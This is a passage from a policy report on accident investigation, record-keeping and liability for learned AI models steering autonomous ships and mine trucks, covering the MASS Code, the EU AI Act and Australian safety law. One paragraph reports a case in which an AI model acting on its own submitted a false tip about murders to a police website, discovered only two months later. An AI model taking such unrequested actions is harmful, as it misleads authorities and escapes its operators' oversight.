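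Incident reporting for autonomous ships relies on rules that predate the Code. Flag states must investigate very serious casualties, meaning the loss of a ship, a death or severe pollution. The duty in the table to report a "defect" is wider and could be more useful. A surveyor would recognise a cracked hull as a defect, but it is much less clear that an owner must report a camera model that keeps mislabelling a type of fishing boat. The Code provides for an additional survey when an investigation under the same SOLAS regulation leads to repairs, and flag states could treat retraining the model as a repair.

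The experience-building phase could fill part of the gap, depending on the reporting template, which IMO has yet to design. Accident reports alone would repeat the problem with British Columbia's counts. The template should also include hours of autonomous operation, so that rates can be calculated, as well as operator takeovers and near misses, since takeovers will be far more common than collisions.

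### What can an investigator learn from a model's logs?

Investigators of the 2014 Jimblebar collision could compare the control system's map with the ground and find an intersection that had not been mapped. At Wilpinjong, investigators found a missing earth bank and a broken sensor. These were specific faults that could be corrected. A learned model might treat boats with blue lamps as pleasure craft, but no line of code or setting would contain that rule.

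An investigator can still learn a surprising amount from the records. Suppose the container ship described earlier has damaged a trawler's nets because its camera model labelled the fishing fleet as pleasure craft. The voyage data recorder holds the radar picture, which shows where the boats were, and the model's log contains the wrong label and the high confidence the model assigned to it. From these records the investigator can establish that the model made a mistake, but not what caused it.

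The investigator next replays the accident by running the recorded images through the same version of the model to check that the mistake recurs, then edits the blue and violet lamps out of the images and runs them again. If the model now recognises trawlers, the lamps probably caused the error. Because any edit can change the model's output, the investigator should also remove something irrelevant, such as lights on the shore, and check that the label stays wrong.

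Investigators can't test a ship's officer this way, because the officer would remember the first encounter with the fleet. The Maritime Executive reports that MAIB concluded the crews in a fatal 2023 collision had not acted "in ample time", but to find out why an officer waited, investigators must rely on memory and testimony. In this respect a learned model is easier to investigate than a person, provided that the right records survive.

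| Record | What it allows an investigator to do | Position under the MASS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, AIS and ship's movements | Reconstruct the encounter without relying on the model | Voyage data recorder |
| Model's outputs | Find the wrong label or command | Covered by the clause on automated decisions |
| Exact sensor input | Replay the accident | Arguably covered by "complete record" |
| Weights, instructions and settings | Run the same version | No express requirement |
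| Operator's display and commands | Find out whether a person could have noticed | Covered where the ship is under remote operation |

Storing the exact input takes the most space. Six cameras with a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080, each taking ten uncompressed colour images a second, produce about 970 terabytes in 30 days. Compressed video at five megabits a second per camera needs only about ten terabytes, which fits on one or two ordinary drives. But compression changes pixels, so a model may respond differently to the compressed images. Designers could avoid this problem by giving the model compressed images during operation, so that the log contains exactly what the model received. They would have to repeat the detection tests on compressed images before approval.

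A replay can give a different answer even with exactly the same input. Many general-purpose models choose their words partly at random. Computers also round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. A supplier that processes several customers' requests together may change that order between runs. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which choice the model makes when two have almost the same score.

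If a model makes a dangerous choice in 10% of replays, an investigator who runs one replay has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The investigator would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Ship and truck developers should therefore record any random numbers the model used, and investigators should report how often an error recurred instead of whether it did.

A replay also explains only the scene the investigator has. After the 2014 collision, a mine could check every intersection on its map against the ground, but nobody has a similar list of scenes that might trigger the same error in a learned model. Investigators could generate variations, such as five lamp colours at six distances, in four kinds of weather and from three angles, for a total of 360 tests. These would show roughly how far the fault extends beyond the original scene, but not whether the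 model makes similar mistakes with tugs or dredgers.

The model version is the easiest record to keep but also the most likely to be missing. A model with seven billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so an operator could keep every version it has used. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, though, the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone asks for it. Investigations are slow, and MAIB (2025) allows 30 days just for consultation on a draft report. A ship whose model is retrained quarterly would have received four new versions in the 14 months since the *X-18* collision.

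Mine regulators' published reports don't record software versions. DMIRS names neither the manufacturer nor the software in the case of the trucks that restarted, and British Columbia's entries describe only what the machines did. NHTSA's crash form has a field for the version of the automated driving software, although companies can ask the agency to withhold the answer from the public. Ship and mine regulators could add the same field at almost no cost and require a file hash as well as a version name.

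The 30-day minimum for keeping logs is too short for learned software. It works for an accident that everyone notices at once, because the operator can secure the data that day. But a developer who discovers in June that a version misreads certain boats may want to know how often this happened in March, and the ship may already have overwritten those logs. Keeping everything for years would be wasteful, so flag states could require operators to keep short extracts for at least a year whenever a person takes over, a runtime monitor intervenes, or only one of the radar and the camera detects a boat.

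### One fault in many machines

In May 2023, staff at a British Columbia mine found damage to a driverless truck after a steering fault. When they reviewed the video, they found that five trucks had driven over the same spilled rock, which the trucks' optical detection system had missed, and that another truck was also damaged (Government of British Columbia, 2023). It is unclear from the entry whether the detection system was learned. A smaller rock that caused no damage would probably have gone unreported, even though the system would have missed it five times.

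Trucks that run the same software repeat the same mistake in the same conditions. Five human drivers might also have missed the rock, but they would have differed in eyesight, attention and habits, and one might have radioed a warning. Two driverless Waymo cars repeated a mistake in this way on a public road in Phoenix in December 2023, when they hit the same pickup within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted the pickup's motion. Waymo later recalled the software in 444 cars.

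Waymo could spot the pattern because it ran every car and received all the data. If many companies adapt one general-purpose model for different machines, nobody may receive all the reports. Suppose that a shared fault causes one accident per 1,000 machine-years and that eight regulators each oversee 500 machines using the model. Each regulator then expects μ = 0.5 such accidents a year. The chance that a given regulator sees at least two in a year is

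1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ) ≈ 9%.

A body that received all eight regulators' reports would expect four accidents a year and have about a 91% chance of seeing at least two. It would recognise the connection only if the reports named the underlying model, because a ferry hitting a buoy and a truck hitting a pickup don't look like the same problem.

Regulators are quite good at finding patterns when they know which part failed. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) grouped two incidents from the same month in which components of concrete-pumping equipment failed and threw out concrete. A shared software fault is harder to find when the reports describe only the accident. MAIB received reports of 1,631 accidents in 2024, according to Out-Law News' *MAIB report flags concerns over ‘human watchkeepers’ in maritime industry*. Three accidents involving the same base model would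 be easy to overlook unless the database had a field for the model.

Confidential schemes can collect near misses that companies don't want to publicise, and Singapore launched one for shipping in August 2026, CNA reports. But these schemes usually protect reporters by removing identifying details. CHIRP leaves out the vessels' names, so readers can't tell whether its account of the collision concerns *X-18*. For learned software, a confidential scheme should keep the model and version even when it removes the ship, the company and the place. If only one ship uses a version, the scheme could withhold that detail until others adopt it.

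### Would the AI developer's own reports help?

Developers of general-purpose models have their own reporting duties, which a ship or mine regulator might hope to use. California already requires incident reports within 15 days, and New York will require them within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The laws' definitions matter more than their deadlines.

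California's law concentrates on extreme events, such as a catastrophe that a model helps cause or a loss of control that injures someone. It would probably not cover a ship that misreads a flag and injures a diver, because the model was doing its assigned job badly and nobody had lost control of it in the law's sense. Even when an accident qualifies, the report goes to a state office that has no particular reason to warn a flag state or a mine inspector in Australia.

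A recent case also shows that a reporting deadline can achieve little when nobody notices the error. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed it in October, along with other unintended actions.

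The harm was slight, and the case would probably not have triggered either state's law. But suppose a developer takes 60 days to discover an incident and both deadlines run from discovery, as California's does. The report would then be due within 63 days of the incident in New York and 75 in California, with most of the delay coming before discovery. On a ship that keeps logs for only the minimum 30 days, the relevant data would have been gone for a month by the time the developer discovered the incident.

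Anthropic was using its own model and had its own records. When a shipping company runs an adapted model on board, the original developer may not receive any data from the ship, and the company may not know that a ferry operator has seen the same error. Requiring operators to report faults, whether or not they have caused harm, would help both more. An operator that can reproduce a dangerous error would have to tell its regulator and the model's supplier within days, and the supplier would have to warn every other operator using that version. SOLAS already requires owners to report defects that affect a ship's safety, so flag states could start by declaring that a reproducible error in a learned navigation model is such a defect.

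## Who is responsible when the model comes from an outside supplier?

If an adapted general-purpose model steers a ship into a trawler's nets, the shipping company will usually be held responsible, even if the mistake began with a model developer that has never dealt with ships. Ship and mine regulators have a lot of power over operators but very little over model developers.

### What the MASS Code assigns to whom

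The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation. The shipping company runs the safety management system and should document how it divides tasks with any remote operations centre. If a separate firm manages the centre, the flag state can allow that firm to hold its own certificates and have its own safety management system.

The submitter should give the flag state enough information to "fully assess the features" of the ship. IMO doesn't require the submitter to be the owner, so it could be a shipyard or a technology firm. If a shipyard makes the submission and then hands over the ship, the owner may never receive all the evidence.

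Only one clause clearly applies further up the supply chain. Under it, those "developing, deploying, or operating software" should have ways to ensure accountability, and the software should be "auditable and traceable" to them. A company that trains a general-purpose model presumably counts as developing software. But the Code provides no certificate for such a company, so the flag state has nothing to withdraw if the company refuses to cooperate. A model is easy to trace to its developer, whose name is usually on the contract, but an audit needs access to the developer's records, and the clause gives nobody a right to see them.

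In *The MASS Code*, a July 2026 opinion article, Ramidi warns that unless companies settle in advance who has authority, accident investigations may turn into contests over "system boundaries and contractual wording". Ramidi proposes a map showing who may change the voyage plan, override the software or authorise operation in a degraded mode. For a ship with a learned model, the map should also show who may change the model.

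### One model, four companies

Suppose an AI company trains a vision-language model and a navigation firm adapts it with labelled pictures of ships. A shipyard installs the system, and an owner runs the ship. In a mine, the supplier of the haulage system would adapt the model, a truck maker or installer would install the system, and the mine operator would run the trucks. The table shows a typical arrangement, and its last two columns are judgements about the rules.

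| Company | Training data | Test results | Power to change the model | Can the flag state compel disclosure? | Can Western Australia's mine regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Original data | General evaluations, probably few on fishing boats or haul trucks | Complete, if the model runs on its computers | No | Perhaps, but hard to enforce abroad |
| Navigation firm or haulage supplier | Data used for adaptation | Detection rates for vessels or vehicles | Adaptation, instructions and surrounding software | Only as submitter, or through the submitter | Yes, if it is within reach |
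| Shipyard or installer | Usually none | Installation tests and trials | Little, beyond choosing which version to install | Only as submitter, or through the submitter | Yes |
| Owner or mine operator | Recordings from its own machines | Takeovers, near misses and logs | Can restrict the system or switch it off | Yes | Yes |

If the ship misreads the fishing fleet's blue and violet lamps, each company has part of the explanation. The AI company may be able to find out whether its data included such lamps. The navigation firm knows which lights it tested, and the owner may have unexamined recordings of earlier near misses.

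An investigator could trace the error by running the recorded images through both the original model and the adapted one. If only the adapted model misclassifies the trawlers as pleasure craft, the adaptation probably caused the error. If both do, the original model probably never could distinguish the two, and the navigation firm failed to notice. The test works only if someone has kept the original model.

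A flag state can still put indirect pressure on the AI company. It may request any document it considers necessary and refuse approval until the submitter provides it. The submitter then has to get the document from the navigation firm, which has to get it from the AI company. This works well when each customer matters to its supplier, but a navigation firm with a few dozen ships is a tiny customer for a large AI company, which might rather lose the sale than disclose its records.

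Using a model with downloadable weights solves part of the problem. The navigation firm can keep its own copy, test it as much as it likes and be sure that nobody changes it. But it may have no contract with the developer beyond a licence that disclaims all responsibility, so it has nobody to ask about the training data.

### Who pays after an accident at sea?

The trawler's owner can claim for the nets without understanding the model. Under the COLREGs, a power-driven ship must normally keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, and this ship did not. The 1910 collision convention divides liability according to fault, so a court might reduce the compensation because the lamps hid the trawler's official lights.

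The shipowner's own claim against the navigation firm or the AI company is much harder, because it depends on the contracts and on showing which company caused the error. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the MASS Code does not allocate liability. The law firm expects claims to spread to remote operations centres and software developers, and suggests that the industry could settle some of these questions by contract.

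Victims may also have a reason to sue a developer directly, because shipowners can usually cap what they pay. Under the 1996 limits on maritime claims, as amended, a ship of 10,000 gross tonnage has a cap for property damage of

1.51 million + (8,000 × 604) ≈ 6.34 million

special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or around $9 million. If the ship did $30 million of damage to a wind farm, about $21 million would remain unpaid. The owner loses the cap only by causing the damage intentionally, or recklessly while knowing it would probably result. A software developer may not be entitled to the cap at all, which gives it a good reason to forbid navigation in its terms of use.

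IMO's Legal Committee, which handles its liability treaties, has made little progress on these questions. Under an earlier timetable, the committee was to adopt or approve treaty amendments or interpretations by its spring 2027 session (Haynes Boone's *New roadmap from IMO for maritime autonomous surface ships*). It was revising that plan by March 2025 (IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025)). In April 2026 it adopted a revised road map but rejected a proposal to set up a working group at the 2027 session, because it considered this premature before the MASS Code was finished (LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry). Without a working group, the committee is very unlikely to settle the treaty questions at that session.

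The committee does reopen liability rules when it sees a gap. At the same meeting it agreed that no international regime covers accidents with fuels such as ammonia and hydrogen when ships burn them for propulsion, and it widened that work to include new technologies. It also heard about a sinking after which claimants could not enforce the ship's insurance. LISCR reports concern that some registries lack the capacity to check insurers properly. Making the shipowner liable does little for a victim if the owner's insurance is worthless, and more complicated software won't make that problem easier.

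### Australian safety law reaches the designer

Australian mine safety law places duties further up the supply chain than the MASS Code does. Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020 puts duties on the mine operator and on businesses that design, make, import, supply or install "plant" (machinery, equipment and their components). A designer must make the plant safe so far as is reasonably practicable, carry out the necessary tests, and pass on the results and any conditions for safe use.

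Several companies can have the same duty at once. Each must meet it to the extent that it can influence and control the matter, and none can transfer it by contract. A haulage supplier therefore keeps its duty even if the mine operator signs a form accepting all risks from the software.

It is less clear whether the AI company is also a designer. A court would have to decide whether a set of model weights is a component of a truck, and whether the company could reasonably expect someone to use the model in a workplace machine. A licence that forbids safety-critical uses would help the company's case, but a press release announcing its first mining customer would weaken it.

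The Act also lets the regulator send a written notice to anyone it reasonably believes can provide information that would help it monitor or enforce compliance. The recipient doesn't have to be under suspicion. A mine regulator could ask a haulage supplier for its detection rates before anyone gets hurt, which is much more than a flag state can do under the MASS Code. Enforcing a notice against an AI company with no presence in Australia would be difficult. But whoever imports the equipment has duties similar to the manufacturer's, so the regulator should be able to act against at least one company in the supply chain.

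### What the EU requires of the model's developer

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws with duties specifically for companies that provide general-purpose models. These companies must document how they trained and evaluated the model, publish a summary of the training content and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. That information should include the type and origin of the training data. A navigation firm could pass much of it on to a flag state, and it would help a surveyor judge whether the data sources are "auditable", as the MASS Code expects. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from many of these documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

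These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. The August 2028 date for AI built into products such as machinery is therefore no longer just a proposal.

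For ships, the Act leaves a gap at the navigation firm that adapts the AI company's model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model of fixed size, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training data. If the AI company trained on 2 trillion tokens (units of text or image data), the navigation firm would have to train on about 670 billion to reach the threshold. A billion tokens of ship images would be a large dataset but far below that amount.

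The navigation firm would thus have no duty as a model provider to document the adaptation, and the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to marine equipment. The AI company would have to document the earlier training, but the adaptation matters more to a surveyor because most of the model's learning about trawlers' lights happens then.

A flag state also can't demand the AI company's full records under the Act. The company provides them on request to the Commission's AI Office and national AI authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, has no role in this system.

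Developers of the most capable models have further duties, but these concern dangers much larger than a shipping accident. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how a developer that follows the code should divide responsibility for systemic risk among its staff. It distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, support and monitor its management, or provide assurance. The same division would be useful along a supply chain, although the code does not require it there. A flag state could, for instance, ask the navigation firm to own the risk that the system fails to detect a boat, and a classification society to provide the assurance.

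### Product liability from 9 December 2026

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised product liability directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and a victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

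If the ship injured a diver in EU waters, the diver could sue the navigation firm, and perhaps also the shipyard or the AI company as the maker of a defective component. A court could order them to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if they refused. This may be the strongest power anyone has to make an AI company disclose its records, but a court can use it only after someone has been hurt.

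The trawler's owner would get nothing under the directive, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes, such as the nets. The directive also covers only products put on the market after 9 December, though a major software update may bring an older product under the new rules.

The AI company would also have a reasonable defence. It could argue that it never offered a trawler detector and that any defect came from the navigation firm's design. A court might well agree, which could leave a seriously injured diver with a claim only against a small navigation firm.

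A separate AI liability directive would have made it easier for victims, including businesses, to prove fault, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Lawmakers are divided over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*), so no one can count on having them soon.

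### Should the operator answer for a model it can't inspect?

There are good reasons to hold the operator responsible first. The operator decides where the ship sails, how many people watch it and whether it avoids fishing grounds. The AI company may not even know that its model is on a ship. Victims also need to know whom to claim against. A fisher with torn nets should not have to work out which of four companies made the mistake before claiming compensation.

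The main objection to holding the owner liable is that liability improves safety only if the liable company can reduce the danger. An owner that can't see the training data or the test results can't tell a good model from a bad one, so it may choose the cheaper one and insure against the consequences. Owners can't check the metallurgy of their engines either, but a classification society has examined the design and watched the tests. Often nobody outside the AI company has done the same for a general-purpose model.

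Leaving all responsibility with operators can also prevent worthwhile repairs. In an invented example, a fault costs each of 100 owners an average of $100,000 a year, and the AI company could fix it for $2 million. The fix would save $10 million a year in total, but no single owner would pay $2 million to save $100,000 a year. Insurers could help, because they cover many owners and would see the pattern if claims recorded which model was involved. Otherwise, the AI company has little financial reason to fix the fault unless it is liable for some of the damage or fears losing customers.

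The operator should remain the first to answer to victims, and each supplier should answer for what only it can know or change. The AI company should answer for the model's known weaknesses, evaluation results and changes. Trade secrets are not a sufficient reason to withhold sensitive records, because the company could show them to a classification society in confidence.

Flag states could start without new powers over AI companies. They could grant approval only if the model's developer agrees in writing to allow such an inspection, keep approved versions available for investigators and report serious faults. Some developers will decline, and their models could still do narrow jobs where a separate safeguard limits the damage, as on the Norwegian research ferry, but a flag state should not let those models control a ship's navigation.
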